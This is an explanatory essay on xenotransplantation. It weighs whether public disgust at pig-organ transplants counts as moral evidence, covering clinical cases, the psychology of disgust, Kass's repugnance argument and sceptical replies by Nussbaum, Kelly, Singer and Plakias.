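# Disgust at animal-to-human organ transplants and whether it counts as moral evidence

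## Animal organs, disgust and what counts as moral evidence

Xenotransplantation means transplanting living cells, tissues or organs from one species into another. Today it usually involves giving a pig's kidney, heart or liver to a person whose own has failed. Surgeons pursue it because human donors supply too few organs. *Molly Falco marks one year off dialysis with a gene-edited pig kidney* (Kroll, 2026) reports that more than 90,000 people in the United States are waiting for a kidney and that surgeons transplant fewer than 30,000 a year. Most people with kidney failure live on dialysis, in which a machine filters the blood, and many feel tired, sick and weak on it.

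Many people are disgusted by the idea of putting a pig's organ in a human body. Some philosophers treat this disgust as evidence that the practice is wrong, while others think it is only a fact about the people who feel it and has no bearing on what surgeons should do.

### From baboons to gene-edited pigs

Doctors tried animal parts in people long before they understood why the attempts failed. *Developing European policy on xenotransplantation* (Al-Haboubi, Boadu and colleagues, 2026) begins its history in seventeenth-century Paris, where a physician and a surgeon transfused lamb's blood into a 15-year-old boy. A later attempt ended in a patient's death, and the French government outlawed the procedure. In 1906 surgeons in Lyon joined a pig's kidney to blood vessels in a 48-year-old woman's arm. The kidney produced urine for about a day and a half, then clotted, and they removed it on the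 third day. Later surgeons used primate organs. In 1984 Leonard Bailey transplanted a baboon's heart into a newborn known as Baby Fae, who died on day 20. A Pittsburgh team under Thomas Starzl reported a baboon-to-human liver transplant in 1993.

Primates had seemed the natural choice because they are closely related to humans, but this also makes it easier for their viruses to infect people. Baboons bear one infant at a time and have organs too small for most adults. Chimpanzees, whose organs are nearer the right size, are endangered, and killing them for parts strikes many people as much worse than killing livestock. Pigs have large litters and reach a suitable size within months, and farmers already raise and slaughter them in enormous numbers.

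A drawback of pig organs is that their cells carry alpha-gal, a sugar that most mammals have but humans lack. Human antibodies attack it immediately and the organ dies within minutes or hours, which is called hyperacute rejection. Pigs also carry retroviruses in their DNA, which clean housing cannot remove.

Gene editing, chiefly with the cutting tool CRISPR, deals with both problems. The two leading American companies have chosen different edits. United Therapeutics uses a pig with ten: six added human genes that make the organ more acceptable to a human body, and four disabled pig genes. Some of the disabled genes produce sugars like alpha-gal, and one controls growth, since the organ might otherwise grow too large for the patient. The eGenesis design, as the company describes it, removes three sugars, adds seven human genes and inactivates the retroviruses. These edits touch a few dozen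 sites in a very large genome, and the organ remains a pig's. The edits also don't make the organs uniform. Breeders in the United States produce most of these source pigs by cloning, and Eisenson, Seizilles de Mazancourt and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's Hot and What's New in Xenotransplantation From the Young Investigator Committee* that clones with identical genes can differ in how strongly those genes work, so two patients with nominally the same kidney may have received different organs.

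### Where clinical practice stands in late 2026

The first living recipients did not survive long. The University of Maryland, Baltimore's *Lessons Learned* recounts the case of David Bennett, who received a gene-edited pig heart in January 2022 and died two months later. Lawrence Faucette, the second heart recipient, lived for 40 days after his transplant in 2023. Richard Slayman, the first living person with a gene-edited pig kidney, died of an unrelated heart problem 52 days after his operation in 2024. A 53-year-old woman at NYU Langone Health in New York, whose antibodies ruled out nearly every human kidney, kept a pig kidney for 130 days.

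Tim Andrews, 66, did better with the eGenesis kidney that surgeons at Massachusetts General Hospital gave him in January 2025. It worked immediately. Mass General Brigham's *How a pig-kidney xenotransplant served as a successful bridge to human transplant* describes an early bout of rejection, which treatment reversed, and then months of ordinary function. After about half a year, Andrews had an infection and his doctors lowered his dose of immunosuppressants. The kidney's small blood vessels became damaged and inflamed, and surgeons removed it that October, after 271 days without dialysis. In January 2026, after 82 days back on dialysis, he received a deceased-donor kidney, which also worked immediately. The New York patient lost her kidney in much the same way, through severe rejection after her doctors cut the same kind of drugs because of repeated infections. The drugs that prevent rejection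 still leave patients more vulnerable to infection.

Molly Falco, a 58-year-old from New Hampshire, has since passed Andrews's record for the longest anyone has lived with an animal's organ. She received her kidney in November 2025 and a year later still didn't need dialysis. She has been in hospital a few times and gets out of breath on stairs, and she hopes the kidney will last until a human one becomes available. She named it Lily, after the flowers her family sent. In KSL's *'I was willing to try anything'*, she says she "practically said yes before doctor really asked the question."

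These patients received their organs under special permissions for people with few other options, but formal trials are now replacing these permissions. EXPAND, United Therapeutics' trial of the ten-edit kidney, begins with six patients and may grow to 50. Surgeons at NYU Langone Health have performed its first transplant. The trial is open to people doctors consider medically unfit for a human kidney, and to people on the waiting list who are more likely to die or go without a human kidney than to get one within five years. The company's second trial, EXTEND, can enroll 50 patients and tests a kidney joined to tissue from the pig's thymus, the gland where some immune cells mature. The company hopes this will lead the recipient's body to tolerate the graft. eGenesis expects to start its 33-patient trial, RESTORE, in early 2027.

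Transplants of other organs are less advanced. United Therapeutics (2026) announced in May that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared a pig-heart trial, EXPRESS, which will enrol at most two people before regulators review the results. One patient has lived 171 days after receiving an auxiliary pig liver, which surgeons removed after 38 days. No living person has yet received a pig lung.

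Transplanted pig organs have so far lasted months rather than decades, and doctors offer them mostly to people with poor alternatives. This matters to the moral argument because objections based on medical risk may weaken as results improve, while an objection based on disgust at using a pig's organ would apply just as much to a kidney that lasted thirty years.

### What disgust is

Psychologists began by studying disgust at food. In 1987, Paul Rozin and April Fallon defined core disgust as "revulsion at the prospect of (oral) incorporation of an offensive object," a definition Fischer quotes in *Disgust as Heuristic*. Unlike something that merely tastes bad, an offensive object contaminates good food, so people no longer want the food after even brief contact.

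On their account, disgust arose because human ancestors ate almost anything, including carrion, and needed protection from poisons and pathogens. Disgust kept them away from dangerous matter, made them gag or vomit if they swallowed some, and produced a recognisable gape that warned others. Missing a poison is much more harmful than passing up a safe meal, so a useful response is quick and errs on the side of refusal. Disgust also spreads by contact, so a stick that has lain in faeces is disgusting even when nobody can detect a trace on it.

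Learning changes what disgusts people. Fischer mentions natto, the stringy fermented soybeans that many Japanese people enjoy, and casu marzu, a Sardinian cheese full of live maggots. Learning can also make things disgusting, as when people who know about germs are disgusted by a sweet that has been on the floor.

A transplanted organ fits this description well. The patient doesn't eat it, but it is still incorporated into the body, since surgeons sew it in, the patient's blood runs through it constantly, and the patient cannot spit it out. If disgust protects the boundary of the body, we would expect a pig's kidney to provoke it whether or not the operation is ethical. That is a reason for caution about treating the reaction as moral evidence, though it falls well short of showing that the reaction has no moral content. Many people who recoil at a pig's kidney eat pork, so something more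 than having pig flesh inside the body must trouble them.

Disgust is also distinct from moral intuition, in which a case seems right or wrong to someone before any reasoning. The two often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A surgical wound may disgust a visitor without seeming wrong. Hiding tips from the tax office and passing on gossip one had promised to keep secret, two of Fischer's examples, seem wrong to many people but disgust hardly anyone. So a person who says that pig organs "just seem wrong" may be reporting an intuition, disgust, or both, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the other.

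### Three claims about one feeling

Arguments about revulsion tend to mix up three claims. The first is that people feel it. Surveys and experiments can test this claim, which is less obvious than it looks. The most common gut reactions that Al-Haboubi and colleagues recorded in Britain were uncertainty, concern and nervousness, none of which is disgust. The second claim is that the revulsion shows the transplant to be wrong. The third is that the revulsion is itself a harm, because it is unpleasant and a patient might have to feel it every day.

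The last two are easy to confuse, since both give revulsion some weight in a decision. To see the difference, suppose a patient could take a pill before surgery and never feel disgust at the new kidney. The pill would solve the problem if revulsion matters because it hurts. But if revulsion matters because it is a sign of wrongdoing, the pill would only remove the sign, and any wrong would remain.

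Whose revulsion matters also depends on whether it counts as a harm or as evidence. As a harm, revulsion gives the person who feels it a reason to refuse the organ. It gives much less reason to stop somebody like Falco, who reports no fear or regret, from accepting one. A stranger's distress at her choice is also a harm, but a small one compared with years on dialysis. If revulsion were evidence that the act was wrong, it would count against Falco's transplant even though she never felt it.

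### When a reaction is evidence

A reaction is evidence that an act is wrong if it is more likely to occur when the act is wrong than when it is not. With R for the reaction and W for the act's being wrong, the condition is

P(R | W) > P(R | not W).

The size of the gap also matters. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that the act is wrong after the reaction equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio P(R | W) / P(R | not W), so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

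Strong evidence can still leave a conclusion improbable. A smoke alarm might sound in 95% of fires and on 2% of evenings without one, mostly because of burnt toast. The alarm is strong evidence of fire, since it is 47.5 times as likely to sound when there is one. But if fires break out on one evening in a thousand, the chance of a fire when the alarm sounds is only about 4.5%.

Suppose, with invented figures, that people recoil at 80% of new medical practices that are wrong and at 60% of those that are harmless. Given that 4 to 3 ratio, someone who began with even odds that a practice was wrong should move from 50% to about 57% on learning that people recoil at it. That is a real shift, but too small to justify a ban. Pointing out that people recoil at many wrong things therefore proves little, because the rate for harmless things matters just as much, and people who defend their revulsion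 seldom mention it.

By this definition, if disgust at a transplant is evidence that it is wrong, then a lack of disgust is evidence, perhaps very weak, that it is not, so the calm of patients like Falco also counts. It also follows that a thousand people who feel disgust for the same reason provide little more evidence than one person does.

Many philosophers hold that if a kind of act is wrong, it is necessarily wrong. This makes the probabilities hard to interpret, because it then makes little sense to imagine two worlds that differ only in whether pig transplants are wrong. The simplest solution is to treat the probabilities as proportions across a range of acts, as the invented example does, or as the degrees of confidence of someone who does not yet know the answer.

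Tracking is a stricter relation. Following a tradition that goes back to Robert Nozick, Fischer sets it out as two conditionals, which for a reaction and a feature of an act run as follows:

- if the feature were present, the reaction would occur;
- if the feature were absent, the reaction would not occur.

A smoke alarm with a dead battery fails the first condition, and one that goes off at shower steam fails the second. A reaction can be evidence without being this reliable, just as an alarm that misses half of all fires is still worth hearing. But even a perfect alarm detects smoke, which is evidence of fire only because the two usually occur together. Revulsion might likewise track some feature of pig transplants very well, such as the crossing of a species boundary, but whether that feature has anything to do with wrongness would be a separate question.

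A defeater is a further fact that removes the support a reaction would otherwise give to a belief. If a smoke alarm goes off and someone remembers the toast they left in the toaster, the alarm is no longer a reason to believe the house is on fire, although it still might be. One possible defeater for disgust at a pig's kidney would be the discovery that the same person is just as disgusted by a kidney from a willing human donor. The use of an animal would then not be the cause of the disgust. The transplant might still be wrong because of what happens to the pig, but the disgust would no longer be a reason to think so.

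Psychological research has to settle whether people are more likely to recoil at the use of an animal's organ if it is wrong than if it is permissible, and how much more likely. An engineer can test a fire alarm by lighting fires and seeing whether it sounds, but moral philosophers have no similarly uncontroversial way to check whether a transplant is wrong. Assuming at the outset that pig transplants are wrong, or that they are harmless, would beg the question. The nearest substitute is to test whether disgust rises and falls with features that nearly all sides agree are morally relevant, such as suffering, coercion and danger to others.

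## Philosophical arguments over whether repugnance is moral knowledge

The best-known defence of disgust as moral evidence is about cloning. Leon Kass, a physician and bioethicist at the University of Chicago, published it in *The New Republic* in June 1997, a few months after scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult's cell. Kass (1998), in *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, a longer version of the essay, argues in roughly these steps:

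1. Revulsion at human cloning is widespread. Believers and atheists feel it, and so do scientists.
2. Some revulsions, such as those at incest, cannibalism and the mutilation of corpses, are sound even though nobody can give a fully adequate argument for them.
3. So the fact that people can't fully justify a revulsion does not discredit it.
4. Revulsion at cloning belongs with these sound revulsions. People feel it because they sense at once that cloning violates things they rightly hold dear, and not because cloning is new or strange.
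5. General revulsion is prima facie evidence of a violation, which means evidence that stands unless someone rebuts it.
6. So the burden of proof falls on anyone who calls revulsion at cloning mere timidity or superstition.

Kass also gives more ordinary arguments, such as that a cloned child could not consent to the risks of the experiment and that people would always compare the child with the person whose genes it shared. But he thinks such arguments capture only part of what is wrong with cloning, and that in crucial cases repugnance expresses a "deep wisdom" that people can't fully put into words through reason.

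Kass also lists rape and murder among the revulsions that need no argument, but they don't help him much, because it is easy to explain what is wrong with them. Incest between consenting adults is a better example. The usual explanation is the risk of genetic defects in children, yet few people would drop their objection on learning that the couple was infertile. Kass reasonably distrusts attempts to reduce the horror of incest to that risk.

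Premise 4 is much weaker. Kass concedes that "revulsion is not an argument" and that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them, so he needs a way to tell wise revulsions from foolish ones. The only one he offers is that wise revulsions respond to things people *rightly* hold dear. But to know whether revulsion at cloning passes that test, we would already have to know whether cloning violates something that deserves protection, and the revulsion was supposed to help us answer that question.

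Kass also gives no weight to people who feel no disgust. If horror at cloning counts as evidence, a thoughtful person's calm should count too, but Kass treats it as a defect in the person: "Shallow are the souls that have forgotten how to shudder." He also cites the public's growing familiarity with in vitro fertilisation and surrogacy as one reason the case against cloning has become harder to make. Although people do sometimes grow callous, if we counted every shudder and discounted every calm reaction, we would have evidence against any practice that had ever disgusted many people.

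May (2016) points out in *Repugnance as Performance Error* that Kass's argument also makes a psychological assumption, that disgust at cloning comes before the belief that cloning is wrong. If people are disgusted only because they already think cloning is wrong, their disgust is a result of that belief and can't also be evidence for it. Only experiments can show whether the disgust comes first.

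### From cloning to pig organs

A defender who extends the argument from cloning to pig organs has to add several premises. One is that revulsion at pig organs is widespread, which surveys can test. Another is that this revulsion comes from a sense of violation, which is harder to maintain for a kidney than for a clone. The disgust that protects people from contamination could easily explain why they recoil at having part of a pig sewn into them. It doesn't obviously explain why they recoil at cloning, because a cloned child is not a foreign substance in the body of the person judging the case.

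The defender must also name something valuable that the transplant violates. Kass's essay is about lineage, the bond between parent and child, and the difference between having a child and manufacturing one. A kidney transplant changes none of these, and the patient's children inherit nothing from the pig. The most likely substitutes are the integrity of the human body and the boundary between humans and animals, but Kass's remarks about procreation do not show that either is important enough to justify forbidding a transplant.

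Kass does not seem to have extended his argument this way. He later chaired the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush. In *Toward a "Richer Bioethics"* (2003), the transcript of a council session on mixing humans and animals, he observes that medicine had long since crossed the boundary with vaccines, heart valves and livers from animals. He asks whether the amount matters, so that a liver might be acceptable and a monkey's paw "a rather different matter." The council took the human-animal boundary very seriously. Its report *Reproduction and Responsibility* (2004) asked Congress to prohibit fertilising human eggs with animal sperm, or the reverse, and placing human embryos in animals, but said that in therapy "we accept the transplantation of animal organs." The report is not a statement of Kass's private views, though he led the council that wrote it.

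Kass has called transplantation "a noble form of cannibalism" (quoted in The New Atlantis), and he lists eating human flesh among the revulsions he considers sound. Yet he also thinks organ donation is acceptable and should be encouraged, according to *Organs For Sale?* (Chirichigno, 2002), a summary of an essay he wrote in 1992. So he lets saving a life outweigh a revulsion that resembles one of his clearest cases. Anyone who uses his argument against pig organs has to explain why saving a life shouldn't outweigh disgust there too. They might answer that the pig dies for the transplant, but anyone can state and examine that reason without relying on disgust.

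### Midgley on the reasons inside a feeling

The British moral philosopher Mary Midgley defended the "yuk factor" without claiming that it goes beyond reason. In *The Myths We Live By* (2003), she names xenotransplantation among the practices she has in mind. In her view, feelings contain thoughts, often ones that nobody has yet put into words, and people who reason coolly are also responding to feelings. Someone who says "yuk" may therefore have an objection, and the sensible response is to help them state it and then weigh it against the arguments on the other side. The abstract of her earlier article, *Biotechnology and Monstrosity* (2000), says that people can spell out and weigh such objections, which can then be "either endorsed or dismissed."

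Midgley admits that disgust can mislead. It may come from a chance association, unfamiliarity, or something purely physical, like some people's horror of cats. Her best example of well-founded disgust comes from the history of cruelty. In the sixteenth century, Montaigne and a few other writers expressed disgust and outrage at judicial torture and the abuse of animals, which most people around them took for granted. The strength of the feeling made others listen, and over the following centuries reformers turned it into arguments and then into a political movement. If Montaigne's contemporaries had demanded a theory before they would listen, they would have been slower to see something true.

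Midgley treats the complaint that something is "unnatural" in the same way. When people call Plato's proposal to raise children without bonds to particular carers unnatural, they are making a claim about what children need, which others can dispute. Her discussion of mad cow disease is closer to transplants. Farmers had fed cattle on animal waste, including sheep's brains, and a disease apparently passed from sheep to cattle and then to people who ate beef. Many people in Britain felt that the industry had brought the disease on itself. Midgley thinks they meant that it was wrong from the start to ignore what kind of animal a cow is, and that anyone who does so should expect trouble, even if nobody could have predicted what kind.

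A similar thought may well explain some people's disgust at pig organs. They may fear that the transplants will bring new infections, or dislike treating a pig as a container for spare parts. Both are serious objections. Judging the first requires evidence about viruses, and judging the second requires an account of what humans owe to pigs.

Midgley instead thinks that opponents of biotechnology are mainly defending the concept of a species against enthusiasts who believe any living thing can be turned into any other. She cites mythical monsters that mix species, such as the minotaur, and the biological point that each species fits its way of life and most hybrids would do badly in the wild. That argument doesn't carry over well to transplants. A woman with a pig's kidney is not a new kind of creature. She won't pass the kidney on to her children, and whether she could survive in the wild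 is as irrelevant as it would be if she were on dialysis.

At the President's Council's 2003 session, two members tried to do what Midgley recommends. The political philosopher Michael Sandel said that a healthy cross between a goat and a sheep might not trouble him, but cows engineered to be blind for human convenience would, and so would pigs altered to lack tails, hooves and snouts. He objected to impairing what an animal can do. James Q. Wilson, a political scientist who had driven cattle to slaughter, was not worried about blind cows. He opposed a cross between a human and a chimpanzee, because nobody would know how to treat it. Neither objection applies to the recipient of a pig's kidney, who is clearly human. Sandel's could apply to the source pig if its edited genes stop it from living as pigs do.

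The philosopher Stella Gonzalez-Arnal doubts that the method works for disgust. She argues that creatures mixed from two species are not unnatural according to current evolutionary biology, that the "yuk" they provoke is probably ordinary, non-moral disgust resting on old prejudices, and that this disgust resists reasoning. If she is right, asking disgusted people for their reasons may produce only excuses. A simple test can help tell reasons from excuses. Suppose a man says he recoils at pig kidneys because of viruses, then learns that breeders have inactivated the viruses he was worried about. If he recoils just as much, viruses were probably not his reason, or at least not his only one. His objection about viruses may still have been good, and Midgley would want it answered, but his disgust adds nothing to it.

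The two defenders, Kass and Midgley, disagree about revulsion that remains when no good reason can be found for it. Kass would still count it as evidence. Midgley uses revulsion as a prompt to look for an objection, and if a patient search finds none worth endorsing, she gives the revulsion no further weight. Konstantin Eckl and his co-authors develop her position into what they call a "tempered" rationalism, which holds that well-ordered emotions can reason, so people can communicate and criticise a reaction like disgust as they would any other judgment.

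### Four sceptical arguments

Fischer sorts the case against disgust into four arguments.

Disgust has led many people to condemn acts that were not wrong, such as interracial marriage and gay sex. In *Somerville is at it again* (2007), the philosopher Russell Blackford writes that kissing another man would repel him, but that this reflects his upbringing or his genes and has no bearing on whether men who enjoy it do anything wrong.

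Interracial marriage is the more damaging example for Kass. In a 1958 Gallup poll, 4% of Americans approved of marriages between black and white people. Many opponents said such marriages violated nature, the family and the will of God, and did not regard their feelings as a reaction to mere novelty. Kass's reasoning would have put the burden of proof on the couples.

Defenders of repugnance reply that every source of knowledge is sometimes wrong. A straight stick looks bent in water, yet we still trust our eyes. But we can tell when our eyes mislead us by feeling the stick or taking it out of the water. Similarly, people learned that disgust at interracial marriage was mistaken by asking whether such marriages harmed or wronged anybody. This leaves open whether disgust is worth anything where no such check is available, but it suggests that where people can ask about harm, consent and fairness,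 they should trust the answers over their disgust.

**Dehumanisation.** The Nazis used the language of disgust to help justify genocide, as have other perpetrators of mass killing. Martha Nussbaum, a philosopher at the University of Chicago, concluded in *Hiding from Humanity* (2004) that disgust is "especially likely to be normatively distorted." She argues that disgust is about contamination and expresses a wish to be pure, immortal and unlike an animal. Since no one can be any of these things, in her view, people project what disgusts them about their own bodies onto groups they despise.

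The historical record shows that disgust is dangerous in politics, but it could still carry moral information. Fear, anger and love of country have also served killers well, and disgust at atrocities has sometimes helped to stop them. Nussbaum's account of what disgust is about is a stronger objection to treating it as moral evidence. If she is right, a pig's kidney is close to an ideal trigger, because it works in a human body thanks to the fact that humans are animals, and disgust at it would express a wish that they were not. Her worry about dehumanisation also applies to transplant patients. Disgust spreads by contact, so people who find the organ repulsive might come to feel the same about the patient.

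**Evolutionary origin.** The third objection is a debunking argument. It holds that if a process would lead people to believe an act is wrong whether or not it was, the fact that they believe it is no reason to think it true. In *Yuck!* (2011), the philosopher Daniel Kelly applies this argument to disgust. He argues that human groups took over a defence against poisons and disease and used it to enforce their social rules, without making it any more sensitive to right and wrong. He concludes that repugnance is "simply irrelevant to moral justification."

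A debunking argument removes support for a belief without showing that the belief is false, so pig transplants might still be morally wrong even if Kelly is right.

The main reply to Kelly is that a capacity's original purpose doesn't settle what it can do now. Human eyes did not evolve for reading, yet literate people recognise letters reliably because teachers corrected them until they could. Disgust can also be trained, as people's differing reactions to fermented and maggot-ridden foods show. If a community trained its members to be disgusted by cruelty, and was right about cruelty, their disgust at a cruel act could be good evidence. A debunker therefore has to look at how disgust was trained as well as how it evolved. But this reply gives little support to revulsion at pig organs. Hardly anyone has had a moral education in xenotransplantation, and their reaction to something so unfamiliar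 is likely to depend heavily on older associations with pigs, meat and dirt.

People differ in how easily they feel disgust, which acts disgust them, and how much weight they give disgust in moral judgments. Political conservatives tend to be more sensitive to disgust than liberals, according to research that May cites. Kelly and Nicolae Morar argued in 2014 that such variation is a reason to doubt that disgust tracks wrongness. If an act disgusts one community but not another, and is equally wrong or equally harmless in both, then one community's reaction is misleading. And if people in the first community would have felt no disgust had they grown up in the second, their reaction depends on where they grew up and not on whether the act is wrong.

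Disagreement about what is disgusting doesn't show that everyone's disgust is unreliable, just as one of two thermometers showing different temperatures may be working perfectly. But a person who owns one of the thermometers needs some reason to think it is the good one. Defenders of disgust at torture can give such a reason by pointing to what torture does to its victims. A person disgusted by pig kidney transplants should become less confident if they meet a calm and thoughtful person who isn't, and can't point to anything that person has missed.

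### Too much or too little

Defenders also have two general replies, which Fischer summarises. The first is that the objections apply to every emotion, since all emotions sometimes mislead people, can serve evil ends, have evolutionary histories that don't match their present moral uses, and vary across cultures. Anyone who rejects disgust on these grounds should therefore reject anger, guilt and empathy as well. The second is that the objections show only that disgust can mislead people about morality, not that it usually does.

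The first reply works against a sceptic who only lists mistakes. It works less well against Nussbaum, who thinks that disgust differs from other emotions in what it is about. Anger normally involves the thought that somebody has done wrong or caused an injury, so an angry person can learn that the injury never happened, or was an accident, and calm down. An empathetic person can misread what someone else feels, but can find this out by asking. Disgust involves the thought that something is contaminating. A disgusted person can learn that a kidney is sterile, but this corrects a moral judgment only if the judgment was about germs. So a sceptic can consistently distrust disgust more than anger, but must rely on this difference and not simply on disgust's bad record.

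The second reply is correct but gives little positive support, as Fischer acknowledges. The value of disgust as evidence, like that of the smoke alarm, depends on how often wrong acts provoke it compared with permissible ones, and neither side has measured this. Kass lists wrong acts that disgust people, and the sceptics list permissible acts that do. Because each side picked cases that suit it, neither list can establish how often disgust is right.

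Disgust's record in similar cases is also more relevant to pig organs than its record in general. Disgust might be a decent guide to cruelty and a terrible guide to sex, and neither would tell us much about surgery. The closest historical parallel is probably vaccination. When Edward Jenner began inoculating people with cowpox, critics objected to putting matter from a diseased animal into human bodies, and in 1802 the caricaturist James Gillray drew patients with small cows bursting out of their arms and faces. Vaccination went on to eliminate smallpox. By contrast, nineteenth-century crowds had good reason to be horrified by anatomists who bought stolen corpses, since the thieves took the bodies of the poor without anyone's consent. But there too, the objection is easy to state without mentioning disgust.

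### Knowing without being able to say why

Kass's third premise, that a judgment can be sound even if the person making it can't justify it, has support from linguistics. May discusses Noam Chomsky's example "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously." English speakers recognise at once that the sentence is grammatical, though it makes no sense, and that the same words in reverse order would not be. Most of them couldn't state the rules that make the difference, but nobody thinks this makes their judgment worthless. They have learned to apply the rules, which is a separate skill from stating them. Some philosophers and psychologists think moral judgment works the same way, which would explain why people interviewed by psychologists often hold on to a moral verdict after running out of reasons for it.

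The comparison with grammar shows that someone who can't say what is wrong with a practice may still have a reason to object to it. But the comparison fails in ways that matter for Kass's argument.

The rules of English depend on how English speakers talk, so if nearly all of them accept a sentence, no further fact could make them all wrong. Kass and most of his critics believe that moral facts are different, since a society in which everyone approved of slavery would still have been mistaken. Speakers' authority over their own grammar therefore does not give people the same authority over right and wrong. Two languages can also have different rules without either being in error. Japanese, for example, puts the verb at the end of the sentence, and English usually doesn't. But two people who disagree about whether a surgeon may transplant a pig's kidney can't both be right unless morality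 is only a set of local rules. If it is, revulsion might reveal the rules of one's own community very accurately, but it would give no reason to stop a patient in a community with different rules from having the transplant.

Linguists can also reconstruct the rules that speakers follow without knowing it, and test them on new sentences. If psychologists did the same for revulsion at transplants, and found that the hidden rule was something like "keep dirty things out of the body," the reaction would be rule-governed, as grammar is, but would have nothing to do with morality.

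Skilled intuition may be a better comparison. An experienced nurse can sometimes sense that a baby is becoming seriously ill before she can say what she has noticed. We trust her because she has seen many babies and found out afterwards which were ill. People who recoil at pig organs have had no comparable training, because they don't find out afterwards whether the transplant was wrong.

### Whether intuitions deserve initial trust

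A broader defence starts from moral intuitions in general. In *Ethical Intuitionism* (2005), the philosopher Michael Huemer argues that if an act seems wrong to someone, they have some reason to believe it is wrong, unless there is good reason for doubt. He thinks all reasoning has to start this way, because every argument rests on premises, and a person who keeps defending those premises must eventually rely on how things seem. Even someone who says that only suffering matters is relying on the fact that suffering seems bad.

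Huemer's principle gives some initial support to a person to whom pig transplants seem wrong. It gives the same kind of support to a person to whom they seem fine, and each has some reason for doubt once they learn that they disagree. As Fischer notes, the evidence on this view is that the act seems wrong, and the disgust merely accompanies it. If a patient is glad to have a pig's kidney and sees nothing wrong with having it, but still shudders whenever she thinks about it, Huemer's principle gives her no reason to think that she has done wrong.

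The philosopher Peter Singer and the psychologist Joshua Greene are much less willing to trust intuitions. Their main example is the trolley problem. Most people think it permissible to divert a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, but wrong to push a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, although this too would kill one person and save five. Greene and his colleagues scanned people's brains while they considered such cases, and found more activity in areas associated with emotion when the harm was "up close and personal." In a 2005 article, Singer suggested that humans evolved a strong emotional reaction to hitting, pushing and strangling, but not to throwing switches, because for most of human history people could only kill one another at close range. He argued that it can't matter morally whether a method of killing was available to our ancestors, so we should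 not treat the difference between the two reactions as evidence of a moral difference. Greene made a similar case in 2008, and added that philosophers who defend the footbridge reaction by appealing to rights may only be rationalising an emotion.

Singer does not think this undermines all of ethics. He believes that some moral judgments, such as that five deaths are worse than one, come from reasoning and have no such evolutionary explanation. Critics reply that this judgment looks like another intuition. Since the 1970s, Singer has argued that animals' suffering counts as much as similar human suffering. Debunking disgust does not affect this view, his best known, because he bases it on consistency and not on how anyone feels about animals. Someone could accept his argument against relying on revulsion and still conclude that breeding pigs for their kidneys is wrong.

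The philosopher Selim Berker objected in 2009 that the brain scans and the evolutionary story contribute very little to arguments like these. The arguments depend on the premise that the difference between pushing a man and flipping a switch doesn't matter morally, which is itself a moral intuition. The same applies to pig organs. If researchers found that people recoil at a kidney because it came from an animal, this would not discredit the revulsion on its own, since some people believe that an organ's animal origin is morally important. The revulsion would be discredited if people recoiled much more after seeing a photograph of the pig covered in mud, because nobody thinks that mud on the pig makes the operation morally worse.

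## Theories of how disgust could indicate wrongness

If disgust is evidence of wrongness, something must make wrong acts more likely to disgust people than permissible ones. Kass doesn't explain what that might be. In *The Good and the Gross* (2013), the philosopher Alexandra Plakias advised anyone who trusts disgust to name a property that it tracks. She suggested that moral disgust tracks bad behaviour that is likely to spread.

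### Bad behaviour as a contagion

Plakias proposed that disgust protects people from bad behaviour much as it protects them from germs. Behaviour spreads because people copy those around them. Someone who sees others dropping litter, for example, is more likely to drop some too. Disgust at bad behaviour would keep people away from it and so make them less likely to copy it. Good behaviour also spreads, so she limited the claim to behaviour that the disgusted person already views negatively. She presented this as the best case available to people who think disgust is good evidence of wrongness, but did not claim that they are right.

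Fischer first asks whether disgust tracks contagious behaviour. If it did, people would feel disgust at any contagious behaviour they considered bad. But many people disapprove of taking office supplies home, copying ideas from websites without credit, and laughing at jokes about racial stereotypes. These behaviours all spread easily, and hardly anyone finds them disgusting.

A defender could make the weaker claim that the acts people find morally disgusting tend to be contagious. Fischer thinks this is probably false because disgust puts people off such acts, so news reports about bestiality, for example, do not make it more popular.

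The claim can be revised again to say that morally disgusting acts would have spread if disgust had not stopped them, just as measles is rare in a vaccinated town only because of the vaccine. But doctors have watched measles spread through unvaccinated towns, whereas researchers have no society without disgust to study. Fischer also describes an apparent counterexample. In 2001 Armin Meiwes, a German computer technician, advertised online for a man willing to be killed and eaten, found one, and killed and ate him. Few acts are more disgusting, yet this one would hardly have spread even among people incapable of disgust. Most people would not volunteer because they want to live, those who did would die, and everyone else would lock up the killers because of the harm they do. Anger might also have stopped the practice just as well as disgust.

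Even if the revised claim is true, a defender still has to connect contagion with wrongness. Fischer poses a dilemma: either contagion helps explain why disgusting acts are wrong, or it doesn't.

If it does, the patched claim doesn't help, because the fact that an act *would* have spread in a world without disgust doesn't make it worse. Actually leading others to behave badly does make an act somewhat worse, but usually not by much. In Fischer's example, a man raped and murdered a woman. His act was wrong because of what he did to her, and it would have been just as wrong if nobody had ever been inclined to imitate him.

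Even if contagion doesn't explain why an act is wrong, it might still be a sign that the act is wrong. Fischer grants that contagious behaviour that is widely disapproved of probably tends to be wrong. But this is as true of stealing office supplies as of committing atrocities, so it gives disgust no special role. And nobody can say whether acts that would have spread without disgust tend to be wrong.

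Plakias's proposal also can't show whether pig kidney transplants are wrong. The transplants are contagious in her sense, since a surgeon who sees a colleague succeed is more likely to try one, but their spread is bad only if they are wrong. Plakias herself wrote that whether an act is really immoral is "a question for normative ethics, and not for moral psychology." Her proposal might still give people who already object to pig organs a reason to act quickly.

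Plakias has since stopped treating disgust as the basis for moral judgments. In *The Response Model of Moral Disgust* (2018) she argues that disgust follows a moral judgment and communicates that judgment to others. Disgust deters people from copying the act, and by showing it on their faces they rebuke the offender and warn bystanders. She evaluates disgust by whether it is a *fitting* response to wrongdoing, and she thinks it sometimes is, because violations of norms are contagious.

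Plakias also answers Fischer's everyday examples, arguing that whether behaviour spreads depends on what else is holding it back. If a town punishes people who fail to recycle, few will copy them and disgust is unnecessary, but without punishment disgust becomes fitting. So she expects moral disgust mainly where the law is absent or out of date, as with undetected cheating and new biotechnology. This is a reasonable account of cheating, but it doesn't deal with all of Fischer's cases. Hardly anyone is punished for laughing at a racist joke, and such laughter spreads, yet it seldom disgusts people. Plakias could reply that disgust would be fitting there even though few people feel it, but then her theory would no longer explain which acts disgust people.

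Her newer account still treats a stranger's grimace at a pig's kidney as evidence that the stranger thinks the transplant violates a norm. The grimace is about as strong a piece of moral evidence as the stranger's stated opinion would be, and the same reaction from a thousand people is comparable to an opinion poll.

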